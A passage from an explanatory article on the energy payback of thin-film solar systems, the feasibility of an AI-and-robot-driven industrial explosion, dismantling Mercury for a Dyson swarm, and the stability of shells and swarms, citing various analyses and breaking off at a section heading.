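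In general, a source with payback time T can grow at a rate of at most 1/T, which gives a doubling time of about 0.69T. An economy that runs on these panels cannot grow faster than this for long, even if nothing else limits it, because its factories need energy, which the panels cannot supply any sooner. Using energy more efficiently would allow faster growth only until efficiency stopped improving.

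Actual growth would be slower. If half the energy went to homes and other industries, the field would take 42 days to double. If the panels wore out after 30 days, they would produce only enough energy to replace themselves.

### The least energy a material can cost

Energy payback time depends on how much material the system needs per watt delivered and how much energy it takes to make each kilogram of that material. This energy cannot fall below the Gibbs floor, the thermodynamic minimum for making the material.

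Iron ore is mostly iron oxide. Removing the oxygen takes at least 742 kilojoules per mole of oxide, which contains 112 grams of iron, so the minimum is 6.6 megajoules per kilogram of iron. Aluminium binds oxygen more strongly, and its minimum is 29 megajoules per kilogram. A process that used only the minimum energy would have to run infinitely slowly, like a Carnot engine.

The most efficient plants make iron and aluminium with about twice the minimum energy or less. Much of that energy goes into breaking chemical bonds, which no invention can avoid. The rest drives the reactions at a useful speed and replaces lost heat. Decades of engineering have barely changed the ratio of energy used to the minimum, partly because saving more requires extra heat exchangers and better-controlled furnaces, which take energy to build.

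Other materials take more energy to produce relative to their theoretical minimum. Copper's minimum is below zero, because the sulphur in its usual ores releases more energy as it oxidises than it takes to free the metal. But producing a tonne of copper means digging up and crushing about 200 tonnes of rock. Titanium production still uses an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace that process has failed.

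Anyone who wants a much shorter payback time therefore has more to gain from using less material than from making it more efficiently.

### A power system built to last one year

Most of the mass of a modern silicon panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors, but Binder's panels need to last only one year. They are plastic films less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, containing two stacked layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick. Machines would unroll the films over the ground and pin them down with steel staples.

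The film, including its staples, weighs about 100 grams per square metre, slightly more than office paper. An ordinary panel weighs roughly 11 kilograms per square metre. Making a square metre of the film takes 4.1 megajoules. Almost half of that goes into the plastic, nearly 30 percent into aluminium oxide coatings that keep out moisture, and only 7 percent into the perovskite.

Binder assumes a sunny site that receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The panel is 25 percent efficient and loses a fifth of its output to dust, heat and internal wiring, so it delivers 40 watts per square metre. At that rate, the panel takes 1.2 days to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

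The rest of the system takes longer. These are the figures for a version that stores power for the night and sends it 1,000 kilometres, in megajoules for each watt of average power delivered:

| Part | With today's processes | At the Gibbs floor |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 0.047 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.572 | 0.200 |
| Storage | 0.174 | 0.048 |
| Total | 0.900 | 0.295 |
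| Payback time | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

**Wiring.** Copper cables carry the current at 1,500 volts to a converter in the middle of each hectare. The converter raises the voltage, and bare aluminium wires on steel towers carry the power away at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential. Doubling the voltage halves the current, so the wires need only a quarter of the metal to lose the same percentage of the power. But higher voltages also need taller towers, and the total cost is lowest at around 500,000 volts.

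The long-distance line accounts for more than half of the energy needed to build the whole system. A system with storage that used its power on the spot would have an energy payback time of 4.3 days, compared with 28 days for one that sent it 3,000 kilometres. Better solar cells would therefore help relatively little. If the film were only 19 percent efficient, close to the best large perovskite module so far, the 1,000-kilometre system's payback time would be only about half a day longer.

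**Storage.** The batteries turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge, then let the iron rust in air to release electricity. They return only about 55 percent of the energy put in, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion batteries. But iron ore is so cheap that the iron batteries take far less energy to build. For a 1,000-kilometre line, batteries shorten the payback time from 12.3 days to 10.4, because a line without them must carry the midday peak and so needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium.

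The batteries hold roughly 12 hours of average output, enough for a night but not for a run of cloudy days. Three days of storage would roughly double the payback time.

### From a ten-day payback to a 16-day doubling

A payback time of 10.4 days would let the system double every 7.2 days if energy for materials were the only constraint. Delays and factories make growth slower:

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
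|---|---|
| Materials made at the Gibbs floor | 2.4 days |
| Materials made with today's processes | 7.2 days |
| Time to process the materials and install the system | 8.7 days |
| Energy and time to build the factories | 16 days |

Delays matter because energy spent on an unfinished panel could have gone into one that was already working. In a system that doubles every 16 days, a joule spent 16 days before construction ends is equivalent to two joules spent at the end. Binder assumes that robots work round the clock and factories stand side by side, so the average joule is spent only 2.4 days before the system starts working. Much of that delay comes from waiting for sunrise, because a field finished in the evening produces nothing overnight.

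Building the factories takes more energy. One cell for smelting aluminium takes about 2.6 trillion joules to build. In a year it makes 810 tonnes of aluminium, which takes 62 trillion joules, so about 16 days of production uses as much energy as building the cell did. Over a full year of use, building the cell adds only 4 percent to the energy needed to make the metal. In an economy that doubles every 13 days, however, the average cell is less than 19 days old, and building it adds more than 80 percent.

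Binder made similar estimates for 36 processes. For each one, he multiplied its share of the payback time by the time its equipment takes to process as much energy as went into building it. The products add up to 154 square days. If λ is the fraction by which the system grows per day, then

10.4λ + 154λ² = 1

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time it takes to build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Binder allows two or three weeks for most factories and up to five for aluminium cells and porcelain kilns, whose linings crack if they warm up too quickly.

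No one builds factories that fast today. Denain and Rivière (2026) say in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the quickest in China take six to nine months and that most Western countries need two years or more. If all of Binder's factories took six months, the same method would give a doubling time of about a month. Binder also calculated that if the factories used as much equipment as today's do, the doubling time would be 32 days even without delays. The 16-day estimate is therefore optimistic, but energy alone would still allow very rapid growth under either less favourable assumption.

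### Why today's solar economy grows more slowly

The payback time of 1.6 years for today's technology comes from economic statistics. Governments publish input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder combined US tables covering 398 industries with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to calculate the fastest growth such an economy could sustain if it reinvested everything it made.

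Binder found that an economy using American methods from 2017 could double in about a year if robots and computers replaced all human workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows a choice of methods from 1947 onwards and leaves out equipment that only human workers need, such as offices and driver's cabs. This shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months. Old methods help because a steelworks in 1947 used more workers but less machinery per tonne, which is an advantage if robot labour is cheap.

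An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that it would take closer to two years than one to double at today's costs. Electricity would be the main bottleneck, because the solar power supply takes 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, while an ironworks or machine-tool factory can do so in less than a month.

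The payback time of Binder's minimal system is more than fifty times shorter, mainly because the system is so light. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years. For almost all of that time, the machine contributes a negligible share of output, so it makes more sense to build something cheap and replace it soon. Binder also discussed cheap, disposable infrastructure in an interview with Forethought, a research organisation.

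Disposable panels could make sense even after growth stopped. If a system had an energy payback time of 10.4 days and needed replacing every year, making the replacements would take about 3 percent of its output. The figure is 4 percent for a silicon panel with a payback time of one year and a life of 25 years. But a civilisation using disposable panels would also have to dispose of or recycle a huge amount of plastic and metal every year.

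### What the design takes for granted

Nobody has shown that such a thin panel can survive a year of wind, rain and sunlight. One catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Rapid growth would make early failure less of a problem. If each panel lasted only three months, the system would be about fifty times larger by the time the first ones failed, so replacing them would take little of its output. But a storm that destroyed old and new panels together would be a serious setback.

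At 100 trillion watts, about five times humanity's present power use, the system would need more iodine and caesium than current reserves contain. Builders could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks they could design panels without caesium. Tin would run short before the system reached a thousand trillion watts.

Covering all of the Earth's land with the film would deliver about 6,000 trillion watts, roughly 300 times what humanity uses now. A system that began at today's level of use and doubled every 16 days would run out of land after just over eight doublings, or less than five months.

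**Chips and robots.** Binder's calculation covers the power system and the factories that make it, and assumes that robots are abundant. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder accepts that they might limit growth more than energy does. A reader of Part 1 argued that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck because they are so hard to make. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers could make up for long lead times by building more plants. That helps if money is the constraint, but it is less certain to help if only a few suppliers know how to make a crucial machine.

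Robots are scarce at present. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and had been doubling production every six months. The tightest constraint they found was the supply of precision gears for the joints. Existing gear factories could make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if they had no other customers. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their estimate leaves out robots building robots, which would matter more later.

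**Institutions.** The calculation allows no time for permits, land disputes or political opposition. It also leaves out the years needed to shift today's economy from making mostly consumer goods and services to making mostly machines. When Binder modelled that shift with present methods, electricity generation took about four years to double and another two to double again. He expects regulation to slow the process but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer than those that did not. The tables of industrial purchases provide no evidence for this political claim.

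### What fast-growing organisms prove

Living things already reproduce much faster than any power system. A report by Davidson and Hadshar on robot growth, together with its readers' comments and Binder's study, gives these doubling times in good conditions:

| Organism | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Fastest algae and cyanobacteria | A couple of hours |
| Duckweed, a small floating plant | 1.3 to 4.5 days |
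| Fruit flies | A few days |
| Rats | About six weeks |

Algae grow this quickly, despite storing only a few percent of the sunlight they receive, because they are so thin. A layer of algae 5 micrometres deep contains about 1 gram of dry matter per square metre, which holds roughly 20 kilojoules. If the layer stores 4 percent of sunlight averaging 200 watts per square metre, it collects that much energy in about 40 minutes. Binder's film delivers five times as much power from the same light but takes 200 times as much energy to make.

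Organisms also need little energy to get their raw materials. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's report *The industrial explosion* pointed out that plants take in carbon dioxide as a gas and find salts already dissolved in water. Animals need even less energy because they eat compounds that other organisms have made. Industry has to break up and melt rock, and the reader estimated that making machinery takes around 100 megajoules per kilogram.

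Algae powered by sunlight can copy themselves within hours, so no law of physics prevents this. A machine able to run an industrial economy might not be able to match them, because it would have to supply electricity, form large rigid structures and send energy over long distances, which algae cannot do. In Binder's 1,000-kilometre design, the transmission line alone accounts for more than half of the payback time, and any machine that sent power that far would face a similar delay. Binder thinks that microscopic machines doing all their work locally might double in several days.

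Shrinking ordinary machines might also speed them up. An engineer who read *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* argued that most industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, and estimated that a miniature workshop could copy itself in about five weeks. The engineer named ovens and electric motors as exceptions.

### The industrial explosion

In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought cite how quickly organisms can double in number to argue that physical production could eventually grow extraordinarily fast. They expect advanced AI to direct human workers at first, which they estimate could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers. Once robots could build more robots and the factories to make them, the number of robots would grow exponentially. Later machines might work at the scale of molecules.

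Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first robot factories would double in about a year. In one calculation, American manufacturers' buildings and equipment are worth about twice the value the manufacturers add each year. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which better management by AI might cut to one or less. In another, a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories lengthens this to one or two years, and removing the cost of human office work shortens it to about one.

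Davidson and Hadshar then expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers learn from experience. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times. If the same holds for robots, the time they take to double in number would halve after every one to five doublings. They estimate that the Earth could support about 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as have been made so far. By then, the doubling time would have fallen to a few days on their cautious assumptions and a few hours on their middle ones. Their most aggressive assumptions give less than a second, which is impossible for a physical machine and shows how far the method extrapolates beyond the evidence.

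They check these figures against fruit flies and rats, and originally described doubling times of days or weeks as an upper limit on speed. A reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, and one of them agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. Machines might double faster than fruit flies, or they might be slower because they have to do much more than a fly can. Epoch AI accepts fruit flies as evidence that physical things can double quickly, but calls the comparison "weak evidence" about AI because the answer depends so much on the choice of organism.

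Other readers looked for specific bottlenecks. One cited studies that put the energy payback time of solar panels at one to four years, and concluded that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself any faster. Another replied that duckweed copies itself in days. The first reader agreed that lighter panels could shorten the time, but expected fragility to set the limit. Binder's design supports the reply but does not resolve the concern about fragility.

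A reader also raised a concern about mines, noting that finding and assessing a deposit usually takes more than a decade, followed by 1.8 years of planning and 2.6 years of construction. A co-author replied that slow construction need not slow growth, because an economy that doubled every year could start eight times as many mines every three years. This works if someone has already found the deposits. Mines started three years early would tie up resources that could otherwise have grown eightfold, but mining is only about 1 percent of output, so the economy could probably absorb this. The argument would fail for a system that doubled every 16 days, since three years would contain 68 doublings. Growth that fast would require people or robots to open mines within weeks.

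The estimates also assume that the economy reinvests everything it produces. Today it reinvests about a fifth, and at that rate robots would take five times as long to double. If half of output went to consumers, Binder's doubling time would rise from one year to 20 months. One reader doubted that people would want so many goods. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But tenfold growth is only a little over three doublings, so people would need some other motive to continue much further, such as an arms race or a wish to settle space.

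Industry has occasionally come close to the slower of these growth rates. Denain and Rivière found that American fighter plane production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months, and that tank production grew even faster. These industries converted existing car factories and drew on a much larger economy, so they are only a partial guide to how fast a whole economy could copy itself. They make annual doubling more plausible, but none of the cases Denain and Rivière studied came close to doubling in weeks. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible but thinks the analyses "say very little about its likelihood".

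To reach type II, a civilisation would need about 44 doublings to get from humanity's present power use to the Sun's whole output. These would take just under two years at 16 days each, or 88 years at two years each. The Earth has land for only about eight of them, so the other 36 would have to happen in space, where nobody has yet built a mine or a factory. If builders there could match even the payback times of today's solar panels, energy payback alone would delay a swarm by no more than about a century.

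## Is there enough matter and energy to build a swarm around the Sun?

Mercury has more than ten times the mass needed for a swarm of thin-film collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The Sun gives off enough energy in 80 minutes to lift all of Mercury's material into space. A shortage of matter or energy is unlikely to stop the builders. They would have more trouble delivering energy to Mercury without melting their mining machines, and making machines that can copy themselves far from the Earth.

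### How much material a swarm needs

A sphere at 1 au has an area of about 2.8 × 10^23 square metres, so covering it at one kilogram per square metre would take 85 percent of Mercury's mass. According to Wright, a shell one centimetre thick would need roughly Earth's mass. A swarm at Mercury's average distance of 0.39 au could catch the same light with less than a sixth of the area.

| Collector | Kilograms per square metre | Mercury masses needed at 1 au | Mercury masses needed at 0.39 au |
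|---|---|---|---|
| Film as light as a solar sail | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.0006 |
| Binder's one-year solar film | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Iron sheet half a millimetre thick | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary silicon panel | 11 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| Shell one centimetre thick | 21 | 18 | 2.7 |

The figures for the two films leave out most of a working swarm. The factories and computers that use its power also need radiators, and keeping everything at 300 kelvins would take a radiating area about three times that of the sphere at 1 au. Thin films also need struts to hold them flat and some means of turning them towards the Sun.

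Shielding is heavier still. One centimetre of aluminium weighs 27 kilograms per square metre, so shielding 1 percent of a swarm's area with it would make a film of 0.1 kilograms per square metre almost four times as heavy on average. Collectors also wear out. If they lasted 25 years and nobody recycled them, replacing a swarm of Binder's film would use up the rest of Mercury in about 270 years.

The material must also contain the right elements. Peters's partial swarm needs 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, about 40 percent of Mercury's mass. But Mercury is only about 30 percent rock, and rock is roughly a quarter silicon, so the planet's rock contains perhaps a fifth of the silicon that design requires. Binder's film is mostly plastic, which needs hydrogen, and Mercury has very little hydrogen. A swarm made from Mercury would have to rely on the elements that are plentiful there, mainly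 iron, magnesium, silicon and oxygen.

### How much energy it takes to dismantle a planet

Lifting a kilogram from Mercury's surface and out of its gravity takes about 9 megajoules. As miners removed material, the planet would shrink and its gravity would weaken, so the average over the whole job is only about 5.4 megajoules. The total, called the gravitational binding energy, is 1.8 × 10^30 joules. For a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R it is

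U = 3GM²/5R

where G is the gravitational constant.

Dyson's 1960 proposal used Jupiter instead. He estimated that dismantling and rearranging it would take about 10^37 joules, or 800 years of the Sun's output. The formula gives about 2 × 10^36 joules, or 170 years, so Dyson's figure leaves a generous margin for waste. But collectors can be thousands of times thinner than the shell Jupiter could supply, so a civilisation needn't start with Jupiter, the hardest planet to take apart.

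Comparing these totals with the Sun's output can be misleading, because the builders can't use all of that output until the swarm is finished. The construction time depends on how much power they have at each stage.

| Power source | Power (watts) | Time to supply Mercury's binding energy |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present supply | 1.9 × 10^13 | 3 billion years |
| All the sunlight that falls on Mercury | 1.7 × 10^17 | 340,000 years |
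| One percent of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^24 | 5.5 days |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 79 minutes |

A civilisation that relied on solar panels on Mercury's surface would need hundreds of thousands of years to take the planet apart, even with perfectly efficient machines. To finish sooner, it would have to turn the first material it mined into orbiting collectors and use their power to mine more.

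A lighter swarm would need less energy. Lifting enough material for collectors weighing 0.1 kilograms per square metre at 1 au would take 11 minutes of the Sun's output. Manufacturing them would probably take more, another 50 minutes at the 4.1 megajoules per square metre that Binder calculated for the film.

### Mining Mercury with its own collectors

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) set out the best-known plan for such a feedback loop in *Eternity in six hours*. They asked whether a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach, and calculated that the launches would need at most about six hours of the Sun's energy output. To supply that energy, they proposed taking Mercury apart and building a Dyson swarm from it.

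Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors are large, light mirrors that orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun and focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass would provide 3.92 kilograms for each square metre of mirror, equivalent to the half-millimetre iron sheet in the table of collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the reflecting film to be only about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which leaves almost all of that mass for struts.

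The plan makes five assumptions:

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- One-third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches the planet as usable power.
- One-tenth of that power lifts material into space, and the rest goes into processing or is lost.
- It takes five years to turn mined material into a working collector in the right orbit.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

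The first square kilometre of collectors delivers about 3 billion watts. One-tenth of that power can lift 33 kilograms a second off Mercury, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. If the machines lift only suitable rock, that is enough for some 1,300 square kilometres of mirrors. These mirrors come into use over the following five years and power a much larger round of mining. On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

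In this plan, time is scarcer than energy. Once a mirror is working, it takes only 33 hours to supply the energy to lift its own mass off Mercury, but the material then spends five years in processing. If A is the area of working mirrors and τ is the processing time, a simplified version of the loop is

dA/dt = k × A(t − τ)

where k is about 270 per year, because each mirror can lift its own mass about 270 times a year. With a processing time of five years, this equation also gives a total of about 31 years. Changing only the processing time has a large effect:

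| Time to turn rock into a working collector | Time to finish the swarm |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.5 years |
| 5 years | 31 years |
| 10 years | 56 years |
| 25 years | 120 years |

The energy assumptions matter much less. If only a hundredth of the power went into lifting instead of a tenth, the project would take about 50 years. Lifting the unsuitable rock as well would add about four years.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little, because exponential growth completes the swarm in a few rounds as long as the feedback loop works. The equation supports this for the energy assumptions. But the schedule lengthens almost in proportion to the processing time, and the assumed five years is a guess about factories that nobody has designed. The larger uncertainty is whether the loop could keep running as the power grew.

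### Could Mercury shed the heat?

Towards the end, the plan would send more than 10^23 watts to Mercury. Mirrors alone could keep delivering at most about 5 × 10^21 watts to a planet of Mercury's size, because focused sunlight cannot make a surface hotter than the Sun. The plan is still consistent with the second law of thermodynamics, though some critics have concluded otherwise, because the collectors first convert the light into work and then beam that work to the planet. Work can be concentrated without limit, as long as the collectors give off their waste heat elsewhere.

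But the machines on Mercury would give off waste heat too. If at least half of the 10^23 watts became heat on the planet, the surface would have to be hotter than 10,000 kelvins to radiate it away. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the pseudonymous blogger thequantummilkman calculated how long disassembly would take if the surface had to stay cool enough for machinery. The table applies the same method to two cases. In the first, half of the power lifts material and half becomes heat. In the second, a tenth lifts material, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, and the rest becomes heat on the planet.

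| Surface temperature (K) | Heat Mercury can radiate (watts) | Time if half becomes heat | Time if nine-tenths becomes heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2 × 10^18 | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 | 6.8 × 10^19 | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 | 3.4 × 10^20 | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 53 years | 470 years |

Only the first row looks realistic for ordinary machines. Iron and rock melt at or below around 2,000 kelvins, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000. On the original schedule, the surface would reach its heat limit after about two decades, and then progress would slow drastically.

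Storing the heat inside the planet would not help for long. According to thequantummilkman's calculation, Mercury would warm by more than a degree every second at the Sun's full power, even if the heat spread evenly. But heat travels through rock far too slowly to reach most of the interior.

One better answer is to process the material in orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves suggest launching raw material to a factory in space, which would keep much of the power not used for lifting away from Mercury. If nine-tenths of the power used on the planet went into lifting, dismantling it would take about 1,500 years with its surface at 1,000 kelvins.

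Lighter collectors would help more. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance, made of film weighing 0.1 kilograms per square metre, would use just over 1 percent of the planet. If half of the power became heat and the surface were at 1,000 kelvins, lifting that much material would take under 300 years. With film as light as a solar sail, it would take about 14 years. Waste heat therefore rules out dismantling the whole planet in 31 years with ordinary machines, but it doesn't rule out building a thin swarm within a few centuries.

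Asteroids are another possible source of material, and they could be dismantled faster than Mercury. For bodies of equal density, binding energy rises with the fifth power of the radius, while the surface that can radiate heat rises only with the square. A body with a tenth of Mercury's radius could therefore be dismantled in a thousandth of the time at the same temperature, and miners could work on many at once. The asteroid belt's total mass is about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, less than 1 percent of Mercury's. Spread over a sphere at 1 au, this mass would come to 8.5 grams per square metre, which is enough for a sail-like film but not for Binder's. Asteroids in the belt also receive about one-fiftieth as much sunlight per square metre as Mercury, so the miners would probably need power beamed from collectors closer to the Sun.

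A more speculative idea is to throw rock a few hundred metres up and have a passing satellite catch it. Much of the waste heat would then appear in the satellite. The method would be about 50 percent efficient by thequantummilkman's rough estimate, but it is unclear how large the satellite would have to be to survive the impact, or how soon it could make another catch.

### Ore and electronics

Mercury is about 70 percent metal, but most of the metal is in a core beneath roughly 400 kilometres of rock. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that the surface has less iron, so the first collectors might have to use other materials. They also note that the miners would eventually need to cool the core, though its heat might help power the work.

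A thin swarm would not need metal from Mercury's core. The planet's rock has a mass of about 10^23 kilograms, over three times what collectors at 1 au would require if they had a mass of 0.1 kilograms per square metre. But metals are harder to extract from rock. Separating aluminium from its oxide takes at least three times the energy needed to lift the aluminium off Mercury. Many of the Earth's rich ores formed where hot water dissolved metals and left them in concentrated deposits. Mercury probably has few such deposits, so miners there might have to process ordinary rock and discard most of it.

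Mercury's surface conditions make mining harder. Project Dyson, a website about building a swarm, gives a daytime temperature of up to 700 kelvins and a solar day of 176 Earth days. A fixed solar array near the equator would be in darkness for about 88 Earth days at a time. Machines could avoid both the heat and the long night by following the line between day and night, which moves at a slow walking pace of 3.6 kilometres an hour at the equator, but heavy smelters and launchers would be difficult to move even that fast.

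Electronics may be harder to produce than metal. Chips have long supply chains on Earth, and nobody has built a chip factory anywhere else. Importing chips from Earth would help a small colony, but not a complete swarm. Even if each square metre of collector at Mercury's distance needed only one milligram of imported parts, the total would be 42 trillion tonnes. At a million tonnes a year, delivery would take 42 million years.

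A design with few chips would reduce the problem. Most of the area in Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm is mirror, and one small set of controls might steer a very large mirror. Builders could also use older, simpler electronics that are easier to make. They would still need to make some electronics locally before the swarm had grown very far.

### Can machines copy themselves reliably?

Self-replication matters because a conventional project could never build enough factories. Project Dyson describes a 2021 proposal by Shubov for solar-powered factories on Mercury whose number would double about 50 times. This would turn one factory into about 10^15, provided each generation could make everything the next one needed.

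The factories could still multiply if many of the copies were faulty. If half of the new factories failed in each round, reaching the same number would take about 86 rounds of copying instead of 50. Errors that later copies inherit are more dangerous. If one part came out 1 percent larger in every generation, it would be 64 percent too large after 50. Factories could prevent this by checking each part against a fixed standard, such as a wavelength of light, and by comparing their instructions with stored originals. These methods are well established, but nobody has tested them in a factory that makes all of its own measuring equipment.

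Armstrong and Sandberg answer doubts about replication by assuming that humans will eventually be able to do anything that nature does and to automate any task they can perform. An acorn weighing a gram, for example, builds a large solar-powered structure that produces more acorns. They also cite NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon and argue that later generations should be able to improve on it.

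As with fast-growing algae, this suggests that such machines are possible, but doesn't show how soon a factory could copy itself on Mercury. The mass of a replicator is also uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg choose 30 grams for their interstellar probes, but give 500 tonnes as a cautious upper limit, based on a detailed 1980 design by Robert Freitas. That machine would have taken 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it collected its fusion fuel slowly. A solar-powered factory would avoid that delay, but it might have others.

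A factory that only partly replicated itself, making its own heavy parts and importing its chips, could still produce many square kilometres of collectors before imports became a serious burden. People could also repair machines or redesign parts that kept failing. Neither approach would be enough to build a complete swarm, but both would give builders time to learn to make the remaining parts locally.

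### How close is humanity to starting?

Wright estimated that the solar panels in Earth orbit in 2023 had a total area of 0.1 square kilometres. That is about 4 × 10^-19 of the area of a sphere around the Sun at 1 au. The total has probably grown since. In a March 2026 regulatory filing, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments*, the rocket company SpaceX reported operating more than 10,000 satellites. If each had 100 square metres of panels, their combined panel area would be about one square kilometre.

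SpaceX now plans to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres for AI. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) conditionally authorised the plan on 25 November 2026. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that the network, named Starmind, would orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometres above the Earth. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all of them by 2040. The company had asked for an exemption from such deadlines.

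SpaceX describes its network of orbital data centres as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", as quoted in the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The regulator used similar language when it approved the plan, according to Imperatrice (2026), in *Civilisation de Kardachev de type II*.

The satellites' size limits how much sunlight they could collect. They would be 70 to 75 metres across, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). If every satellite were a solid square 75 metres on a side and always faced the Sun, a million of them would have an area of about 5,600 square kilometres and catch 7.7 × 10^12 watts, or 2 × 10^-14 of the Sun's output. At 25 percent efficiency, they would generate 1.9 × 10^12 watts, about a tenth of humanity's present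 power use. That power alone would give the network a K of 0.63. The true figure will be lower if the panels do not fill the whole square.

This would still be at least several thousand times the area of the panels now in orbit. But the area would have to double about 45 more times to catch all of the Sun's light at 1 au. The FCC's last two stages require a tenfold increase in five years. At that rate, the remaining doublings would take about 70 years.

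Launching satellites from the Earth could not sustain that rate. Low orbits would run out of room first, because even a complete shell 1,000 kilometres above the ground would catch less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Larger swarms would have to orbit the Sun, and rockets from the Earth could not supply those either. SpaceX says its Starship rockets could eventually carry millions of tonnes to orbit each year. At 10 million tonnes a year, launching enough film for a swarm at 1 au would take 2.8 trillion years, about 200 times the age of the universe, even if the film weighed only 0.1 kilograms per square metre.

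Starmind could give engineers experience in mass-producing collectors, radiators and computers that work in space. It would not test mining, refining or self-replication away from Earth, and a swarm could not grow far without them.

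## Could a finished swarm survive?

Even if builders could mine planets and copy factories in space, they would still have to maintain the finished swarm. If a complete swarm at 1 au were left unguided on random orbits, collisions would break it into fragments within days. Steering could keep it intact for far longer, but worn-out collectors would need replacing for as long as the swarm existed.

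### Why not build a solid shell?

A rigid shell has no separate parts to collide, but it would drift into its star and buckle under the star's gravity.

The drift happens because a star exerts no net pull on a uniform spherical shell around it. If the shell moves off centre, the star pulls harder on each part of the near side, but more of the shell is now on the far side, and the two pulls cancel exactly. Wright shows that the pressure of starlight also cancels, for a closed shell of any shape, so neither force brings the shell back after a small nudge. Thrusters could push it back, but they use propellant. By Wright's rough estimate, a shell with Jupiter's mass, disturbed by a Jupiter-sized planet 1 au away, would use up its whole mass as propellant in about 200 years, even if the Sun's entire output powered the thrusters. A lighter shell would last longer.

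Buckling is harder to prevent. A separate collector can stay up by orbiting, but a shell cannot orbit as a whole, so each part presses inwards on its neighbours. McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, calculates that a shell at 1 au would need a material about seven times as strong for its weight as graphene. But a thin shell crumples long before the load crushes its material. Wright finds that, to avoid buckling, a shell ten metres thick with the density of water would need to be about a billion times as stiff as carbyne, the strongest known material. Making the shell much thicker does not help, because it would eventually weigh more than the Sun and collapse under its own gravity. A film of 0.8 grams per square metre could float on the pressure of sunlight without buckling, but it would still drift.

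McInnes, an engineer at the University of Glasgow, found an exception to the drift problem. In a system of two stars, or a star and a planet, a rigid shell around the smaller body can stay centred if that body has less than a ninth of the combined mass. The shell and the body inside it orbit the larger body together, and small displacements do not grow. The shell would still need an impossibly stiff material, and it would catch very little light. A star's output rises with roughly the 3.5th power of its mass, so a star at that limit, with an eighth of its companion's mass, gives off less than a thousandth as much light as its companion.

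### How soon would the collectors collide?

A swarm avoids the stresses in a shell, but its orbits can cross. To catch light leaving the star in every direction, the collectors need orbits with many different tilts, and any two circular orbits of the same size cross at two points.

The astronomer Brian Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimated how long an unguided swarm would last. Suppose N collectors, each of area A, move in random directions at orbital speed v through a shell of radius R and thickness d. In a time t, one collector sweeps through a volume of Avt. The shell's volume is about 4πR²d, so there is one collector for every 4πR²d/N of space. A collector can expect its first collision when it has swept through that much:

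t = 4πR²d / (NAv)

The covering fraction F is NA/(4πR²), and the orbital period P is 2πR/v. Substituting these gives

t = (P / 2πF) × (d/R)

The collision time t is therefore the orbital period P divided by the covering fraction F, to within a factor of about six. For a complete swarm at 1 au, with a shell as thick as its radius, P is one year and F is 1, so t is 0.16 years, or 58 days.

This is the average wait for any particular collector, but the first collision anywhere in the swarm would come much sooner. If each collector covered one square kilometre, a complete swarm would have about 2.8 × 10^17 of them, so the first collision would happen almost at once.

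### How fragments multiply

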